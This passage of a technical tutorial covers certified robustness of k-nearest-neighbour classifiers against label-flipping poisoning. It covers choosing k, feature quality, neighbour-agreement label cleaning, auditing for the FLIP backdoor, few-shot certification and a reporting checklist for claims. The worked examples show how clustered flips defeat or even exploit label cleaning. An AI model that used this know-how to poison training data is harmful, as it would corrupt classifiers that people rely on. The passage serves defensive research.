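No single k suits both inputs. The radius peaks at about m/2, when k is close to m, so a small cluster limits the radius for any k.

If class A has only those 30 examples, the classifier can never predict A once k exceeds 60. In general, a class with m examples cannot win a two-class vote once k exceeds 2m. Just below that limit, at k = 59, A needs the votes of all 30 examples to win, so flipping the label of any one stops the classifier from ever predicting A.

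Jia and colleagues found the same trade-off on real images. A smaller k gave higher accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned examples grew. Their default k of 5,000 equals the number of training images in each CIFAR10 class, so a unanimous vote would have to include every image of the winning class.

It is sensible to set the budget first, compute certified accuracy at that budget for several values of k, and choose the one with the highest certified accuracy among those whose clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) is acceptable. The analyst should check each class separately, since the average can hide a rare class that no longer wins votes. Comparing values of k requires labels the attacker cannot change, because the vote count is not valid if k was chosen using exposed labels.

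### Better features

Better features widen the margin without changing k. If a share p of an input's neighbours belongs to the right class, the expected two-class margin is k(2p − 1). At k = 101, raising p from about 70% to 90% changes a typical vote from 71–30 to 91–10 and increases the radius from 20 to 40.

This probably explains most of the 43.0-point gain in certified accuracy that Jia and colleagues reported in 2021 when they switched kNN from standard features to CLIP features on CIFAR10. The standard features were histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed summary of the directions of edges in each part of an image. Both runs used 500 poisoned examples and k = 5,000, so a label had to lead by about 1,000 votes to be safe. Newer encoders may do better. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* reports a kNN accuracy of 96.3% on CIFAR10 for DINOv2, a public image encoder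 trained without labels, but does not calculate certified accuracy.

Like the CLIP result, a label certificate assumes a clean encoder. A poisoned encoder could place any image with a trigger next to the wrong class, even if no labels were flipped. Jia and colleagues left pre-trained features out of their main comparison for this reason. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) lists several known attacks of this kind, some of which target CLIP. They include poisoning the unlabelled images used for pre-training and editing an encoder's parameters directly.

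### Cleaning labels by neighbour agreement

A defender can also use neighbours to look for flipped labels before training. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a method with two settings, a number of neighbours k and a threshold η between 0.5 and 1:

1. For each training example, find the k nearest neighbours among the other training examples.
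2. Find the most common label among those neighbours and its share of the k votes.
3. If the share is at least η, give the example that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.
4. Optionally, repeat the whole pass until no label changes.

Each pass uses the labels as they stood at its start. With two classes, the most common label among a point's neighbours always has at least half the votes. Setting η to 0.5, as Paudice and colleagues did in their main experiment, therefore replaces every point's label with the most common one among its neighbours, regardless of the original.

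The experiments tested the method on a linear classifier with 100 training examples from each of three datasets. The attack chose flips one at a time, retraining the classifier to find the most damaging one. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rose 2.8-fold on breast tumours, 4.5-fold on spam and 6.0-fold on the digits 1 and 7. After cleaning, the error was close to its original level on tumours and spam, and slightly above it on the digits. Cleaning also made the classifier slightly less accurate when there was no attack. The defender chose k using 100 validation examples that the attacker could not alter.

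This attack was designed without considering the cleaning. Paudice and colleagues expected aggressive attacks to flip examples far from the boundary between classes, where the false labels stand out because unflipped examples surround them. They left for future work the case where flipped examples support one another's false labels.

To see why such flips matter, suppose six training examples all belong to class A and lie so close together that each one's five nearest neighbours are the other five. Let η = 0.6.

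| Flips from A to B | Neighbours of a flipped example | Neighbours of an honest example | Labels after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 A, 0 B | 4 A, 1 B | All A |
| 2 | 4 A, 1 B | 3 A, 2 B | All A |
| 3 | 3 A, 2 B | 2 A, 3 B | Every label swaps |
| 4 | 2 A, 3 B | 1 A, 4 B | All B |

Cleaning repairs one or two flipped labels. With three flips, cleaning swaps every label and a second pass swaps them all back, so step 4 never ends. With four, the false labels are the local majority, and cleaning spreads them to the two correctly labelled examples. Raising η to 0.8 prevents the swapping, but four flips still turn the whole group into B's.

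Cleaning can even reduce the number of flips an attack needs. Suppose five points labelled A lie at the corners of a horizontal regular pentagon, each one unit from its centre. Two more A points lie together half a unit below the centre, and the query is one unit above the centre. The corners are 1.41 units from the query and the lower pair 1.50, so at k = 5 only the corners vote. Without cleaning, an attacker must flip three of them to change the prediction.

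Adding cleaning with three neighbours and η = 0.6 reduces the number of flips the attacker needs from three to two. Each corner is 1.12 units from the lower pair and 1.18 from the next corner, so the pair makes up two of its three neighbours. If the attacker flips the pair to B, cleaning relabels all five corners as B and the query's prediction changes. Cleaning also changes the pair back to A, because two of each point's three neighbours are corners that were labelled A before cleaning, so the attacker's flips disappear from the data.

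A radius calculated from cleaned labels is therefore not a certificate against flips in the original labels. To get a certificate, the analyst would have to include the cleaning step in the analysis, as with retuning k.

Attackers who insert examples have exploited the same weakness. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, 2018) evaded detectors based on nearest neighbours by placing poisoned points near one another. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes the same criticism of filters that drop examples whose labels differ from those of their neighbours. A label-flipper cannot move examples, but can flip the labels of those that are already close together.

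One response, from Gulciftci and Gursoy's *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025), is to compare the majority label among an example's nearest neighbours with the majority in a neighbourhood twice as large, and flag the example if the two differ. If ordinary A's surrounded the group of six, this test could expose a local majority of B's. Gulciftci and Gursoy designed it for inserted points, and it flagged more legitimate examples than their other defences did. An attacker with enough flips could also change the majority in the larger neighbourhood.

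### Auditing labels for a backdoor

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, from October 2026, tested neighbour agreement against a label-only backdoor attack called FLIP. Flipping 3% of the CIFAR10 training labels makes the trained network assign the attacker's chosen class to images with a faint wave pattern. In the version meant to make trucks be classified as deer, the poisoned network misclassified 99.7% of trucks with the pattern.

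The audit scores each training image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. The experiment changed only the features used to find the neighbours. It measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with a flipped label scores higher than a randomly chosen image without one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

In the version that relabels dogs as cats, the audit had an AUROC of 0.546 on features from the poisoned network and 0.967 on DINOv2 features. On features from the same type of network trained on clean labels, it reached 0.995. The clean-label network is only a control, since a defender with clean labels would not need an audit, but it shows that the network's design did not cause the low score. Training on the false labels had moved the mislabelled dogs in among the cats, where their neighbours had the same label.

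Even an AUROC of 0.967 leaves many mistakes when only 3% of labels are false. An audit that deleted every image when most of its neighbours had a different label removed 2,728 images. These included 67.7% of the flipped images, but about 1,700 of the deleted images had not been flipped. After the model was retrained on the remaining data, the attack still worked on 53.6% of dogs with the pattern, down from about 95%. On trucks, the audit caught 91.3% of the flips and reduced the attack's success rate to 8.6%.

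Other audits that deleted the same number of images showed that AUROC can be a poor guide to the safety of the retrained model:

| Audit, dogs to cats | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Similarity to class centres | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The audit with the lowest AUROC produced the safest model. This can happen because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while deletion removes only the top-ranked images.

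The class-centre audit lost this advantage against an attacker who knew about it and picked flips to evade it. It then found only 1.4% of the flips, while neighbour disagreement found 58.5%. But when each audit deleted 5% of the data, the attack still succeeded 24.2% of the time after the class-centre audit and 22.2% after neighbour disagreement, a difference too small to establish with three training runs. Nearby flips also lowered one another's scores, as in the group of six.

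The results cover one dataset, one network design, one working trigger and one budget. DINOv2 was probably trained on many pictures like those in CIFAR10, so the audit may work less well on medical scans or satellite images. The paper also found no reliable way to choose the audit's k without knowing which labels were false. It tested only deletion, and the model under attack was a neural network. For kNN, the equivalent of retraining is to run the vote again on the remaining data, which takes much less computation. The advice to find neighbours using features learned without the exposed labels applies to the vote as well as to the audit.

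### When only fifty labels exist

Few-shot learning adapts a pre-trained model to a new task with a handful of labelled examples. Lai and colleagues studied this in October 2025, using CLIP and similar models with five classes and ten examples per class. One altered example is then 2% of the data. On the CIFAR-FS image dataset, they compared kNN with their own method, LeFCert:

| Altered examples | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
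|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, certified accuracy | 80% | 76% | 48% | 0% |
| LeFCert, certified accuracy | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |

For each class, LeFCert measures the distance from the test image to each of the ten examples, then discards the largest and smallest distances. The recommended setting discards four of each and uses the middle two. An attacker who controls only a few examples therefore cannot change the score by an arbitrarily large amount. LeFCert also uses the class names, which the attacker cannot change, and this accounts for much of its lead.

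Better features and a better rule cannot compensate for having too few labels. When a class has ten examples, a kNN prediction of that class can have at most ten votes, so flipping five labels always at least ties the vote. LeFCert also drops to zero at five, when the attacker controls half of one class.

Lai and colleagues require every class to keep ten examples after the attack. Their guarantee for LeFCert therefore covers a swap of two labels, which counts as two changes, but not a single flip, which leaves one class with nine examples and another with eleven. The test also used only 50 images, so 96% means that 48 predictions were both correct and certified, with a margin of error of several percentage points.

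The comparison omits CLIP's zero-shot classifier, a useful baseline that classifies images from the class names alone. Because it uses no labelled examples, flipping labels can't affect it, and its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every attack budget. Anyone with so few labels should check whether using them improves accuracy over this baseline by enough to justify the risk of an attack.

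### A checklist for a published claim

To interpret a certified accuracy, a reader needs to know which attack it covers. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) is a good example of how to state this. It sets out what the attacker knows, can change and wants, and what the defender sees and may do. It also names stronger attackers that it did not test.

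The following report on an invented spam filter covers the points that matter for kNN:

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 10,000 training and 1,000 test messages; half of each set is spam |
| Budget and reason | 20 flips: no user account labelled more than 10 messages, and the budget allows for two hostile accounts |
| Exposed labels | All training labels; staff checked the test labels |
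| Attacker | Knows the data and every setting; may target any message |
| Features and distance | Fixed text encoder that never used these labels, assumed clean; Euclidean distance |
| Choice of k | 101, the best of 51, 101 and 201 on a separate set of the same size that staff had labelled |
| Tie rules | Vote ties impossible; among equal distances, the lower row number votes, in an order fixed without labels |
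| Other uses of labels | None: no cleaning, rebalancing or feature selection |
| Type of bound | Exact for each prediction; conservative for accuracy when one attack must serve all messages |
| Strongest attack found | 20 flips reduced accuracy to 89.6% |

The results belong beside the clean accuracy, at several budgets:

| Flips | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 92.0% | 88.0% | 71.0% | 12.0% | 0% |

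A reviewer should first check that the reported numbers are possible. With k = 101, no prediction can survive 51 flips, so any higher figure in the last column would be a mistake. If k were 100, a prediction with a margin of 40 votes would survive 20 flips only if ties went to the original winner. Without a stated tie rule, a reader couldn't tell whether it survived.

Another common risk is counting stable but wrong predictions towards certified accuracy. If 732 of the 1,000 predictions cannot change under 20 flips, but 22 of those 732 are wrong, the certified accuracy is 71.0%, not 73.2%.

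With 20 flips, the filter's true worst-case accuracy under one shared attack lies between 71.0%, which the certificates guarantee, and 89.6%, the accuracy measured under an actual attack. Calling the filter "89.6% accurate under attack" would be wrong because a stronger attack may exist. A joint bound could narrow the gap. When comparing two methods, a reviewer should also ask whether one has a looser proof. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* obtained much larger radii for some ensembles just by analysing the same models more closely.

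Clean accuracy matters because a useless classifier can be perfectly robust. A filter that labelled every message legitimate would have a certified accuracy of 50% on this test set at any budget. If 90% of the messages were legitimate, its certified accuracy would be 90%, well above the sample filter's 71.0%. Reporting certified accuracy separately for each class exposes this problem. For the sample filter, it might be 78% for legitimate mail and 64% for spam at 20 flips.

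Such omissions are common in neighbouring research. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Only about 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy, and most did not discuss what the defence does when there is no attack. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Testing against such an attacker is essential for label cleaning, which has no certificate.

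A certified accuracy also applies only to the test inputs in the report. If the reader applies the 71.0% to similar future mail, a test set of 1,000 messages leaves a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. The error is larger if the analyst chose k on those same messages, because that k may have scored best partly by luck.

The most useful attachment is a file with each test input's true label and its vote count for every class. Readers can then recalculate the certified accuracy for a different budget or tie rule. To check a single set of label flips shared across test inputs, they also need the row numbers of each input's neighbours.
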